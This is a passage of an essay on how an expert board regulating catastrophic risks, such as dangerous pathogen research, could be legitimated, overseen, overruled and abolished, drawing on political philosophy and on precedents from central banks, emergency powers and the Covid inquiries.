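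Where a decision involves wide discretion, EU law often keeps the formal power with an elected or treaty-based institution. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, draws up a plan for each bank, but the plan takes effect only if the European Commission endorses it or if neither the Commission nor the member governments object within 24 hours. When the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in June 2017, the Commission approved the plan within hours, and another bank bought Banco Popular the same day for one euro. A catastrophe board could work to the same timetable, except that an experiment should stay stopped if no one responds, so that a government that wants it to go ahead has to say so in public.

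## What could give experts the right to decide

A law can give a board the power to issue orders, but that doesn't establish that people ought to obey them. Suppose seven virologists forbid an experiment that most voters want. The virologists almost certainly know more about the danger than the voters, but the philosopher David Estlund denies that this gives them a right to decide. He calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy.

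In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. But a doctor who is right that a patient needs an operation still needs the patient's consent. Most people never agreed to obey their government, so its authority needs another basis, and Estlund thinks expertise alone cannot provide one. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if economists know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and Estlund thinks a government may use force only on grounds that every reasonable point of view could accept.

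Caplan answered that majorities also boss people around. Estlund agreed. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he explained that his question was not rhetorical, because some bosses may have a good answer to it.

A legislature can give an expert board the right to decide. Elected representatives assign the board a limited job and can take it away again. They choose the members for their expertise, but the members' power comes from the legislature's vote. A board that goes beyond its remit therefore loses its claim to obedience, even if it is right about the danger.

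Other philosophers doubt that Estlund's standard is workable. Mulligan argues that it would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the standard does not rule out every form of rule by the knowledgeable, though he doubts that greater expertise always justifies greater authority.

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* makes a more practical objection. Obeying an expert helps people only if they can work out what the expert requires more reliably than they could judge the matter themselves. Viehoff argues that citizens in a diverse society usually have either no reason to obey experts or reason to obey different ones. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, specialists put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as superforecasters did. A citizen with good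 reason to trust the specialists would want a different board from one with good reason to trust the superforecasters.

### Authority that comes from knowledge

Some philosophers think that expertise can justify authority if the subject is narrow enough. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends rule by what she calls specialized institutions, which meet three conditions:

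1. The institution has the best available knowledge of a subject that is not mainly political, and outsiders could not work out that knowledge for themselves.
2. People therefore have good reason to believe its conclusions on that subject.
3. It can issue orders that the state enforces.

Jeffrey adds that the institution's authority must come from its knowledge. A US regulator whose authority comes from Congress and the president does not clearly qualify, however expert its staff. Her clearest example is a hypothetical reform after Hurricane Katrina, when many people blamed the slow relief effort on the inexperienced head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a presidential appointee, and on local politicians who took too long to declare an emergency. The agency would merge with the National Weather Service, and a finding by the forecasters would automatically trigger its emergency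 powers.

By this definition, a board that gets its remit from a legislature is not a limited epistocracy. It can answer Estlund's objection by pointing to the legislature that gave it power, whereas Jeffrey's institution has to justify its power by its knowledge alone.

Jeffrey argues that limiting experts' authority to a specific subject avoids one of the main problems with rule by experts. People cannot agree on who the political experts are, because any test of political wisdom assumes some view of what good politics is. But medicine and climate science already have their own standards for recognising experts, and most outsiders accept them.

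This is convincing for a question such as how a virus spreads, but less so for the question of who should judge an experiment on that virus. When Michael Osterholm complained about the bird-flu review, he objected that the virologists did similar research themselves, without denying that they were experts.

One of Jeffrey's examples also shows how easily a technical subject becomes a moral one. She suggests that the World Trade Organization had authority to rule on the European Union's ban on seal products because it was the expert body. But in 2014 its appeal judges largely accepted the ban as a protection of public morals, since many Europeans thought the hunt was cruel, and expertise in trade does not make anyone an expert on cruelty. The organisation's members had also agreed by treaty to accept its rulings, so its authority did not depend on knowledge alone.

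### Bias among qualified people

Even undisputed experts may favour people like themselves, and according to Jeffrey, white men held 51 percent of US science and engineering jobs in 2013. Estlund calls this kind of worry the demographic objection. People who pass a test of knowledge may share biases that cancel out the benefit of their education. Cremer and Kemp say something similar about researchers of human extinction.

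Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, applies a similar objection to a proposal by the philosopher Jason Brennan. Anyone who passed a hard exam could join Brennan's council, which could veto any law. Vandamme accepts for the sake of argument that its members would be better at finding the means to a given end, but he doubts that they would be impartial. Some might knowingly serve themselves, because voters could not remove them. Others might mean well but misjudge what a law would do to a poor family or an immigrant, with no election campaign to correct them. An exam could not screen for impartiality, since candidates can fake it.

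Jeffrey replies that an institution with a narrow remit can do only limited harm through its biases. This is a good reply for a board that regulates one kind of experiment, but a weaker one for a board that regulates a technology affecting most of the economy.

Brennan compares his council to the courts that strike down unconstitutional laws. Vandamme answers that judges must justify their rulings by rights that the public has debated and recognised over generations, while council members could defend any view by claiming to be wiser. By this standard, a board that must apply a limit written by the legislature resembles a court. Posner's board, which would have banned any "undue" risk, is closer to Brennan's council. Vandamme would still prefer a council that only advises, because lobbyists have less reason to corrupt it, and he is willing to take the veto away from courts for the same reason.

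### Orders with several options

Jeffrey worries more that experts with legal power can leave citizens with no reasonable way to disagree. She compares the citizens to students whose laboratory director says that their project will fail and forbids the experiments. The students have reason to believe the director, because she knows more, and to obey her, because she is in charge. They could show that she is wrong only by running the forbidden experiments.

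During Liberia's Ebola epidemic in 2014, many people wanted to keep traditional burials, which involved touching the body and spread the disease. Health officials were right about the infection, so they could dismiss objections to changing the burials as unreasonable. But the families also cared about their religious duties, and knowledge of viruses does not show how to weigh those duties against health. Many people refused to comply with the officials' burial rules.

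As a safeguard, Jeffrey argues that an institution should give people several ways to comply, so that they can follow their own values while accepting the experts' facts. If a climate body limited each person's yearly emissions, for example, one person could give up flying and another could heat a smaller house. Everyone must have an option that they can take without giving up a reasonable and fundamental commitment. An order to evacuate or pay a fine would not meet this requirement if some people had religious reasons to stay and could not afford the fine.

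The safeguard works for emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but it is much harder to apply to a dangerous experiment. A board could let the scientists choose between a more secure laboratory, a weakened virus and abandoning the project, which gives them real options provided the safer versions can still answer their question. But this does nothing for the many other people whom the board's order affects. Neighbours cannot opt out of an epidemic if the experiment goes ahead, and patients who would accept the danger for the sake of a cure have no way to do so if it stops.

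The board could instead offer the options to the whole public, for example by drawing up three acceptable versions of the project and letting the legislature choose one. This would respect people's values, but an elected body would make the final decision, so it would no longer be epistocracy by Jeffrey's definition.

### Choosing a government without knowing one's generation

A different argument for giving experts power starts from what people would agree to under fair conditions. The philosopher John Rawls imagined an "original position" in which people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing their wealth, talents or beliefs. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, including equal votes, and would accept economic inequality only under conditions that protect the worst off.

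Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, use Rawls's method to question the equal votes. Their argument has six steps:

1. People in the original position do not know which generation they belong to, so they choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. They know well-established facts. Nuclear war or an asteroid could end humanity, and voters are often ill-informed, biased and short-sighted.
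3. Extinction would destroy the lives and interests that justice protects, and so would permanent worldwide oppression. People in the original position would therefore care greatly about avoiding both.
4. It is doubtful that democracy always reduces these risks as far as possible. Some other liberal system might do better.
5. Rawls allows a liberty to be unequal if the inequality benefits those who have less of it. People with less political power might gain better protection for their lives.
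6. People in the original position therefore have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

Porter and Gibbons call the alternative "political experimentalism". Under this approach, societies could try giving better-informed citizens more power, or choosing legislators by lot, while keeping freedom of conscience, fair opportunity and Rawls's other protections.

They compare choosing between democracy and other systems to betting on several horse races without time to inspect the horses. The bettor sees one colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses could be in worse condition, but he has reason to doubt that the colt will win every race. Similarly, the known faults of voters are a reason to doubt that democracy is always best, but not a reason to conclude that another system is better.

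Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know which system would minimise existential risk, and they do not rule out democracy. Their argument gives one reason against requiring democracy, and other reasons may outweigh it. Rawls thought, for instance, that equal votes support people's self-respect.

The fourth step is hard to deny, but the same doubt applies to other liberties. Nobody can be sure that free speech always minimises existential risk either, since a government that could suppress the mousepox paper might be slightly safer than one that could not. If a doubt of this kind is enough, hardly any liberty is secure. Porter and Gibbons accept that similar arguments might count against some of Rawls's other requirements.

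The third step also gives a reason to keep equal votes. Permanent oppression counts as an existential catastrophe, and people who have lost the vote are less able to stop a government from taking their remaining freedoms. If an unequal system reduced the chance of extinction over a century by 2 percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 3, it would increase total existential risk by about 1 point. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has reliable figures for either effect.

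Experiments would not easily show which system prevents an existential catastrophe, because, as Porter and Gibbons admit, no society can wait for one to find out. They would instead judge systems by how well those systems make informed, long-term decisions in general. Existing democracies do fairly well compared with existing autocracies. Porter and Gibbons reply that liberal institutions such as free markets may explain this, and that an untried system could be liberal without being democratic. That is possible, but an untried system has no record to support it.

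An expert board does not need such a radical argument. If a legislature creates the board and can abolish it, every citizen still has one vote. Rawls also accepted that courts could overrule majorities to protect other liberties. The argument would matter for a board that no elected body could control.

Adam Gibbons offers more practical advice in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, his reply to the objection that well-informed citizens are often more partisan than others. He suggests relying on institutions that already have a good record, such as independent central banks and appointed city treasurers, two examples he takes from the economist Garett Jones. Jones recommends delegation when technical details are crucial and the debate is "less about values and more about facts". A new catastrophe board would have no record, and whether its debates would be more about facts than values depends mainly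 on who chooses the risk threshold.

### Who bears the danger and who benefits

Jeffrey credits the philosopher Thomas Christiano with a simple division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts choose the means. A risk threshold is mostly an aim, because it determines how much danger some people may impose on others. It can look like a means because it is a number that engineers use.

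Suppose a laboratory wants to study a virus to make a vaccine. Each year there is a 1-in-1-million chance of an escape that kills 10 million people, so the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. The vaccine would save 15 lives a year, all of them in the laboratory's own country.

| | Expected deaths a year from an escape | Lives saved a year by the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own country | 1 | 15 |
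| Other countries | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 15 |

A board that adds up lives will approve the project, while one that refuses to endanger people who get nothing in return will reject it. Virologists can estimate every number in the table, but they cannot use virology to decide which rule is right. The model remit above would allow the project, because the chance of an escape does not exceed 1 in a million and the limit applies regardless of who would die.

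Experts still have useful work to do under Christiano's division. For example, they might find that sharing the vaccine would save 10 lives abroad and 5 at home. Both groups would then gain more than they stood to lose, and the project would pass under either rule.

The example also shows a limit to what a legislature can authorise, because people in other countries bear 90 percent of the danger and have no vote in the laboratory's country. If their consent matters, the threshold needs an international agreement.

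Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, recognised the same problem. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe his distinction between two ways of counting harm. If a society adds up days of disability, one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. If it gives more weight to each further day one person suffers, the single long disability counts as worse. Starr thought that democratic governments use a mixture of the two, while autocracies and armies give too much weight to the total. He also believed that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk.

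His own proposal for nuclear power shows how far thresholds can differ. He suggested an upper bound of 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level of danger that people accept in everyday life. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for cancer deaths near a reactor, 1 in 500,000 a year, is 50 times stricter. Part of the gap exists because his figure is an upper bound and the Commission's is a goal, but much of it reflects different judgments about how much danger is acceptable, which no measurement of a reactor could settle.

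Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI developers have taken this choice away from the public. Governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, so companies and AI safety organisations have proposed their own limits. Khlaaf and Myers West, whose paper is mainly about military AI, accuse these groups of using an arms race with China and speculative existential dangers to justify weaker standards than those for other safety-critical systems. They also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways.

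The complaint about who decides is sound, because a company that sets its own limit decides how much danger to impose on people who never agreed to it and may not share the profits. But Khlaaf and Myers West treat companies and safety organisations too much alike, since some safety organisations want stricter limits than the companies do. They also overstate how democratic the nuclear precedent was. They write that broad democratic deliberation largely settled past American safety thresholds, but experts and appointed commissioners, not Congress, set the numerical goals for reactors.

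Voters may also not know whether they prefer a limit of 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. They can more easily compare a project's danger with familiar dangers, such as drowning, and say whether the project's benefits justify it. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could use such comparisons to choose the limit, and the experts could explain what each choice would forbid. The same body would need to decide whether uncertainty should count for or against a project.

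### Deference without control

In her 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont gives a reason not to leave even this kind of choice to experts who would make it well. She argues that citizens do not govern themselves if they must blindly defer to decisions that they cannot understand, question or influence. She accepts that people can delegate tasks and still govern themselves, as long as they keep some control over what is done in their name.

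Lafont also thinks that experts cannot get good results by bypassing the public. Most laws need people's cooperation, so a government that wants better policies has to change citizens' minds. The Ebola epidemic supports her view. After orders to abandon old burial customs met resistance, the World Health Organization issued new guidelines in November 2014 that gave families and local clergy a safe part in the ceremony.

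This practical point is weaker for a board that regulates a few laboratories. Closing one requires the cooperation of its owners and perhaps the police, but not of millions of families. The moral point still applies, because everyone near the laboratory has to live with the board's judgement of how much danger is acceptable. If elected representatives set that limit after a public debate, and the board publishes its reasons, citizens defer to the board mainly on facts, and can check its reasons against those of outside scientists. If the board set the limit itself, citizens have to defer to its values as well.

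### The substitution test

People not yet born cannot take part in such a debate. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari criticise what they call institutional longtermism, the idea that institutions should protect these people by giving significant weight to the very long-term future. They present the philosophers Schmidt and Barrett as its main defenders.

According to Gregory and Maheshwari, Schmidt and Barrett (2025) argue that democracies can reform themselves to serve future people and remain democratic. Institutions matter because they reach far more people than individuals can and often last for centuries, as the US Constitution has. Schmidt and Barrett also doubt that anyone has real expertise about the distant future, which suggests that protecting future people need not mean handing power to experts. Gregory and Maheshwari reply that a researcher who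 has studied AI safety for years still understands AI's dangers better than the average legislator.

They argue that serious protection for the long-term future would need permanent institutions, nearly irreversible decisions, rule by experts, insulation from voters, and priority for future people whenever interests conflict. They test whether the result would be democratic by replacing democracy's main features one at a time. The table applies the same test to a board that has a narrow remit and that an ordinary majority in the legislature can abolish.

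| Feature of democracy | What Gregory and Maheshwari think replaces it | A narrow board that the legislature can abolish |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' power regularly returns to voters for renewal | Permanent bodies whose members may serve for life | Members have fixed terms, and elected politicians choose their successors |
| Later majorities can change earlier decisions | Rules that only a 90 percent majority can change | An ordinary majority can change the remit |
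| Officials answer to the people who live with the results | Officials who claim to answer to future people | Members protect people alive now, but voters cannot remove them during their terms |
| The future stays open to debate | Experts decide how civilisation should develop | The board can stop one class of project but cannot choose society's goals |

The board meets most of the test's criteria. It is weakest on the third row, where many courts and central banks are also weak. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that institutions like the US Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve exist in democracies, but they worry that democratic choice would disappear if enough institutions had such protection. They do not say how many would be too many, so the test does not clearly settle whether adding one more would be acceptable.

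A commenter on the forum objected that the five features are what a committed longtermist might want, not what long-term policies require. A pandemic programme that a simple majority can cancel still does some good while it lasts. The commenter also suggested leaving important decisions to future people, since they will probably know more. This objection is strong, and it fits a limited board better than permanent rule by experts.

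A veto can even leave later generations with more choices. If a board wrongly stops an experiment, the next legislature can usually allow it, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world. But a ban lasting decades could destroy the skills and equipment a later generation would need to resume the work, and a board that could stop a whole technology might shape society as much as any legislature.

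Citizens have good reason to accept a board they are free to abolish, but that freedom, like an override, gives developers less reason to believe the board's threats. A legislature could reduce this problem by delaying changes to the remit by a year or two. Voters would still have the final say, but a developer could not count on a change coming in time to save an unsafe laboratory.

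## How a board is questioned, overruled and abolished

If the public can abolish a board, someone has to be able to tell when it should be abolished. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers whether people could control a superintelligent official. It argues that delegation to human experts works because those who delegate can monitor the experts, assess their performance and take the power back. All three are hard to do with a board on catastrophic risks.

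Monitoring is hard because some of the evidence has to stay secret. The public can't read the New Zealand government's national register of about 42 serious risks. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) reports that officials released part of the register's entry on terrorism after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. The entry rated the threat "very high" after the attacks, but outsiders could not find out the earlier rating, so they could not tell whether the register had been useful.

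Good and bad boards can both go fifty years without a disaster, so it is hard to assess a board or know when to take back its power. After a long quiet period, legislators may abolish a good board because it seems unnecessary, or keep a bad one because nothing has gone wrong.

Rost divides accountability into three parts, following the political scientist Mark Bovens. An institution must show what it does, justify it, and suffer consequences if it does badly. At a central bank, one part can make up for another. If the bank's reasoning is obscure, legislators can still question the governor and see whether inflation is on target. Rost expects all three parts to fail together under a superintelligent official, because each depends on overseers who can judge the work. A board of virologists with secret evidence has a milder version of this problem, because other virologists can check its work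 if they are allowed to see it.

### Reasons, hearings and courts

The mildest check on a board is to make it publish its reasons and votes. The Bank of England publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings, and its governor exchanges open letters with the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, whenever inflation is more than one percentage point off target. A catastrophe board needs to send such letters well before a catastrophe. It could be required to write one whenever a laboratory worker catches a pathogen, or whenever its estimate of the risk from a permitted project rises tenfold.

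Hearings let legislators ask about what the board left out. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), a legal comparison of Britain and the United States, shows that a determined committee can obtain more information than it is legally entitled to. The House of Commons Treasury Committee obtained minutes of private meetings between the governor of the Bank of England and the Chancellor. It also published a confidential report on a bank's treatment of small businesses, although the regulator doubted that publication was legal. Some hearings on pathogens would have to be held in private by a few legislators with security clearance. They could press the board on secret evidence but could not tell voters what they learned.

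Courts can go further and cancel a decision. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to US administrative law for ways to oversee someone more expert than the overseer. Judges who can't tell whether an agency is right can still check whether it considered the whole record and gave its real reasons, rather than ones it thought of later. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had decided that the automatic belts would do little good but had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

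A court could cancel an approval if the board had ignored a member who put the risk at 1 in 1,000, without deciding whether that member was right. The board could then approve the project again with better reasons, so court review mainly protects against carelessness. Since 2024, US judges have also stopped deferring to agencies on what a statute means, so judges rather than virologists would ultimately decide what "more contagious" means in the law.

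### Auditing decisions that had no visible result

A court can rule on a decision only if someone sues, and an owner who has just received a permit won't. An auditor can examine decisions that nobody contested. Peter Gluckman, New Zealand's former chief science adviser, and his colleague Anne Bardsley proposed that the Auditor-General oversee an outside review of the secret register. Boyd and Wilson support this proposal and also want the government to publish most of the register, removing only details that would expose weaknesses.

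An auditor of a catastrophe board could give old case files to outside experts without telling them what the board decided, then compare their answers with the board's. The sample should include refusals, since an audit of approvals alone would find no errors by a board that refuses everything.

The auditor could also check the small predictions behind the board's estimates. Suppose the board has permitted ten laboratories on the assumption that each will have two torn gloves or failed seals a year, or about 20 faults in total. If inspectors count 60, bad luck is not a plausible explanation, and the board's estimate of the risk of an escape is probably too low, even though nothing has escaped. These fault counts are the closest equivalent a catastrophe board has to a monthly inflation figure. They do not test the parts of the estimate that concern events nobody has seen, such as how far a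 new virus would spread.

### Overrides that no government has used

The best-documented government powers to overrule a board are in central bank laws. The table compares two British powers, the second from section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, with the directive in the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985).

| Power | When the government may use it | What it must disclose | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
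| British general power, 1946 | When the Treasury thinks it necessary in the public interest, after consulting the governor | Nothing | No limit |
| British reserve power over monetary policy, 1998 | When the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it, after consulting the governor | The order, which goes to Parliament | 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and three months at most |
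| Canadian directive on monetary policy | When the finance minister and the bank still disagree after consultation, and the cabinet approves | The directive, at once in the official gazette and within 15 days to Parliament | The period written in the directive |

No government is known to have used any of them. The British government came closest early in the financial crisis of 2007–08, when the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, thought the Bank of England was lending too slowly. He asked his officials whether he could order it to act, and they told him using the 1946 power "might be legally possible". Darling decided a public row with the governor, Mervyn King, would be disastrous at such a moment. Parliament later gave the Treasury a narrower power to direct the Bank in crises that put public money at risk.

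The test for using the reserve power is much stricter. In 1997 a Treasury minister told Parliament that Britain's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in the 1992 currency crisis would probably not have met it, but that the oil shock of the Gulf War might have. While an order is in force, the Bank has no legal duty to keep prices stable, so it cannot be blamed for the result.

An override can have a large effect even if it is never used. Until May 1997 the Chancellor set British interest rates on the Bank of England's advice. He never had to issue a direction, because the governor knew the Chancellor would prevail in any dispute. A similar power over a catastrophe board would turn its veto into advice. A broad power also attracts odd requests. In 1953 a member of Parliament wanted the Treasury to order the Bank to have banknotes with the Queen's portrait ready in time for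 her coronation. *Executive Override of Central Banks* points out that a narrow power also protects ministers, since they can tell angry voters that the decision was not theirs.

Having no override is also dangerous, because a government that cannot change a policy may attack the person responsible for it. In 1961 the Canadian government wanted a more expansionary policy than it expected from the Bank of Canada's governor, James Coyne. It asked him to resign, and when he refused, it introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. A Senate committee found no misconduct and recommended dropping the bill, according to *Statement by J. E. Coyne* (1961), which Coyne released that day. He resigned anyway. Parliament then created the directive, which lets a government overrule the Bank's policy. A governor who receives one can comply or resign, according to Carmichael's *The inflation struggle proves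 the case for the Bank of Canada's independence*. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Don’t Take It for Granted*, a brief from November 2025, argues that Parliament should have more say over the directive's use.

Australia nearly abolished its government's power to overrule the Reserve Bank on interest rates. An official review of the bank recommended removing the power, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2024). No government had ever used it, but the reviewers thought its existence threatened the bank's independence. Former governors of the bank unexpectedly opposed the change, Johnston reports in *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay*. The economist Steven Hamilton told senators that the power was a check worth keeping for a national crisis or a serious disagreement, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. The government needed the Greens'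 votes, and the Greens made it keep the power, according to The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* (2024).

### What the Covid inquiries found

Governments can also fail to challenge experts whom they are free to overrule. Sweden's Corona Commission, which the government appointed to examine the country's response to Covid-19, reported in February 2022 that ministers had relied too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency. The commission considered it unsatisfactory that, in a serious crisis, the agency's director-general alone was ultimately responsible for its assessments, and thought the government should have taken the lead. It considered Sweden's preference for voluntary measures fundamentally right, but thought the country should have acted earlier and more strongly in the first weeks. It also noted that Sweden's excess deaths over 2020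 and 2021 were among the lowest in Europe.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, likewise concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that ministers had not questioned scientific advice enough before the pandemic and had heard too narrow a range of opinion. Advisers lacked the freedom to disagree, and the inquiry blamed "groupthink". In its November 2025 report on the government's decisions, the inquiry called the response "too little, too late". It praised the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for the speed and quality of its work, but found that ministers had made the group less useful by not telling it clearly what they were trying to achieve.

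Neither body had a veto like a catastrophe board's. SAGE could only advise. The Swedish agency could issue recommendations and some rules, and by constitutional tradition ministers don't tell an agency how to decide individual cases. But the government had to decide on measures such as a ban on large gatherings, and it could have asked other experts. The findings are therefore evidence about governments deferring to experts rather than delegating decisions to them. They suggest that a government with an override would seldom use it well unless it had a second source of advice. SAGE's difficulty also supports giving a board a written objective, since scientists who don't know the goal have to guess it.

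### Why temporary powers last

An override is a kind of emergency power, and such powers tend to outlast the emergency. Ancient Rome could appoint a dictator with sweeping authority for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the system worked while other Romans could punish a dictator for staying on. Sulla, whose army had taken the city, later held the office with no time limit, and Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life.

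Modern emergencies last because the danger rarely ends on a clear date, and a leader who gives up a power too early will take the blame if the danger returns. Often the same leader decides whether to renew it. Under a US law of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency, but the president can veto its resolution, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019 over the Mexican border.

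Experts can also gain from emergencies. White (2020) observed early in the pandemic that a crisis lets officials present themselves as practical people who know when to set aside the old formulas. The European Central Bank's bond purchases are one example.

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, argued more broadly in a 2021 BBC essay that governments tend to overreact to threats and abuse the powers they take, a habit he called the "stomp reflex". Two days after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, for example, the mayor ordered some 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looters, though many of the reports of violence later proved false. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that power in June, but the government found new legal grounds for emergency rule, including the war in Ukraine.

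The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared constitutions and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with powerful executives may also differ in other ways that affect death tolls, such as how well they build houses.

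The Covid findings count against the first half of Kemp's claim, about overreaction. Both inquiries faulted their governments for doing too little at the start, and the British one estimated that a lockdown a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England's first wave. A government can still do too much after a disaster when it has done too little before it. On abuse, Amanda Edgell and colleagues examined 144 countries from March to December 2020 and found that some governments violated democratic standards badly while others hardly did so at all, with no sign that the violations reduced deaths. Kemp's warning about abuse therefore seems sounder than his generalisation about overreaction.

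Some limits have worked better than others. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule after two years. But ministers imposed England's first lockdown under an older law, which has a 28-day limit like the one on the Treasury's reserve power. They signed the rules on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May, 39 days later. This was within the limit because long parliamentary breaks don't count towards the 28 days, and they don't count under the reserve power either.

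South Africa's constitution looks stricter. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 percent of the members. For Covid, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister renew the powers every month without a vote, and the government kept those powers for two years. A time limit seems to work when someone other than the person using the powers has to vote to renew them, the days are counted continuously, and the government has no looser law to use instead.

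### An override and what it costs

The sixth clause of the model remit lets the government suspend a risk limit for one project. Based on these lessons, the procedure for doing so would have four steps.

1. Trigger. The whole cabinet, not one minister, decides that stopping the project would endanger many lives. It must hear the board first, and the owner can't apply.
2. Disclosure. The government immediately publishes the board's estimate, its own reasons and a list of its meetings with the owner. It may hold back details that would help an attacker, but a legislative committee with security clearance sees everything.
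3. Vote. The override takes effect at once and lapses after 14 calendar days unless the legislature approves it.
4. End. It stops after 60 days, and only a new law can prolong it.

The economist Susanne Lohmann showed why an override should be possible but politically damaging. In the earlier laboratory example, a government gains 50 units by overruling the board in ordinary times, and 950 if only that laboratory can make a vaccine in an epidemic. The embarrassment of overruling should therefore outweigh a gain of 50 units but not a gain of 950. Nobody can measure embarrassment that precisely, but disclosure and a vote both increase it.

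How much commitment each step saves depends on what an owner expects. Suppose the laboratory is worth 100 units, earned evenly over ten years. Its owner could gain 40 by skipping the precautions, partly by opening before its rivals. An owner who complies keeps 60. The chances below are guesses, chosen to show how the steps interact.

| Override rule | Chance the owner expects of an override | What an owner who skips the precautions can expect to keep | Does the owner comply? |
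|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Permanent, by one minister in secret | 70% | 70 | No |
| Permanent, by the cabinet with published reasons | 50% | 50 | Yes, narrowly |
| Permanent, with published reasons and a vote | 20% | 20 | Yes |
| 60 days, with published reasons and a vote | 20% | 0.3 | Yes |
| 60 days, but always renewed | 70% | 70 | No |

The more an owner can expect to keep under a rule, the weaker the board's threat becomes. The time limit preserves the threat best, because 60 days out of ten years are worth only 1.6 units even to an owner who is certain of an override. Routine renewal would remove that protection, so extending an override beyond 60 days should require a new law.

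The calculation fails for a project that takes only a few weeks. A dangerous experiment could be over before the 14 days ran out, so for short projects the legislature should vote first. An override that stops something the board has approved can be simpler. It doesn't encourage anyone to skip precautions, though owners will invest less if politicians often stop approved projects.

### Citizens and the risk limit

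An override applies to only one project. People who think the limit itself is wrong need a way to change it, such as a citizens' assembly, a group chosen largely by lot that hears evidence and then votes. South Korea used a similar panel in 2017. Its new president, Moon Jae-in, wanted to move away from nuclear power, but two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, were already about 29 percent complete. His government paused construction and let the panel decide whether to finish them.

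The organisers surveyed 20,000 people and selected 500 of them to reflect the population. Over about a month, the 471 who stayed to the end studied material from both sides, questioned experts and met for three days. In the first survey, about 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent wanted to stop construction and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5 percent of the panel voted to finish and 40.5 percent to stop. A smaller majority, 53 percent, wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government accepted both results, and construction resumed.

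The panel shows that ordinary people can study a technical dispute and reach a decision that a government will accept even when it had wanted the opposite. It may also show the commitment problem, since people who wanted fewer reactors in general still voted to finish two on which the country had already spent heavily. But the evidence on safety may have reassured them, and the votes don't show which reason mattered more. Either way, a citizens' panel is better suited to reviewing the limit before anyone has built anything than to judging a finished laboratory.

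The Koreans chose between finishing and stopping, which is easier than choosing between a limit of 1 in a million and one of 1 in 10 million. A panel considering the limit would need to see what each figure would forbid, and whoever prepared that material could influence the answer, much as Osterholm thought officials had done by choosing the speakers on bird flu. Cristina Lafont's deeper objection is that everyone outside the panel has to defer to a few hundred people they didn't choose. The panel should therefore only recommend a limit, perhaps every five years, and the legislature should debate it and vote.

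### Expiry dates and abolition

A legislature can also put an expiry date in the law that creates a board, so that the board ends without a vote to abolish it if the law isn't renewed. In 1978 the US Congress created independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials, under a law that needed renewing every five years. Congress let the law lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it lapse again in 1999, when investigations of presidents from both parties had left it with few defenders.

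A catastrophe board's expiry date forces legislators to look at the auditor's findings even when the public has lost interest, but it also lets the board's opponents abolish it just by delaying the renewal. An owner could also plan to open an unsafe laboratory when the board expires. The law can prevent the worst of this by keeping the permit requirement in force after the board is gone and having a ministry take over the decisions.

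Abolishing a board can draw even less attention, because a legislature can end its funding without repealing the law that created it. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment this way in 1995, after the office had advised it on science for more than twenty years. If a catastrophe board's funding were guaranteed, its opponents would at least have to vote openly to abolish it.

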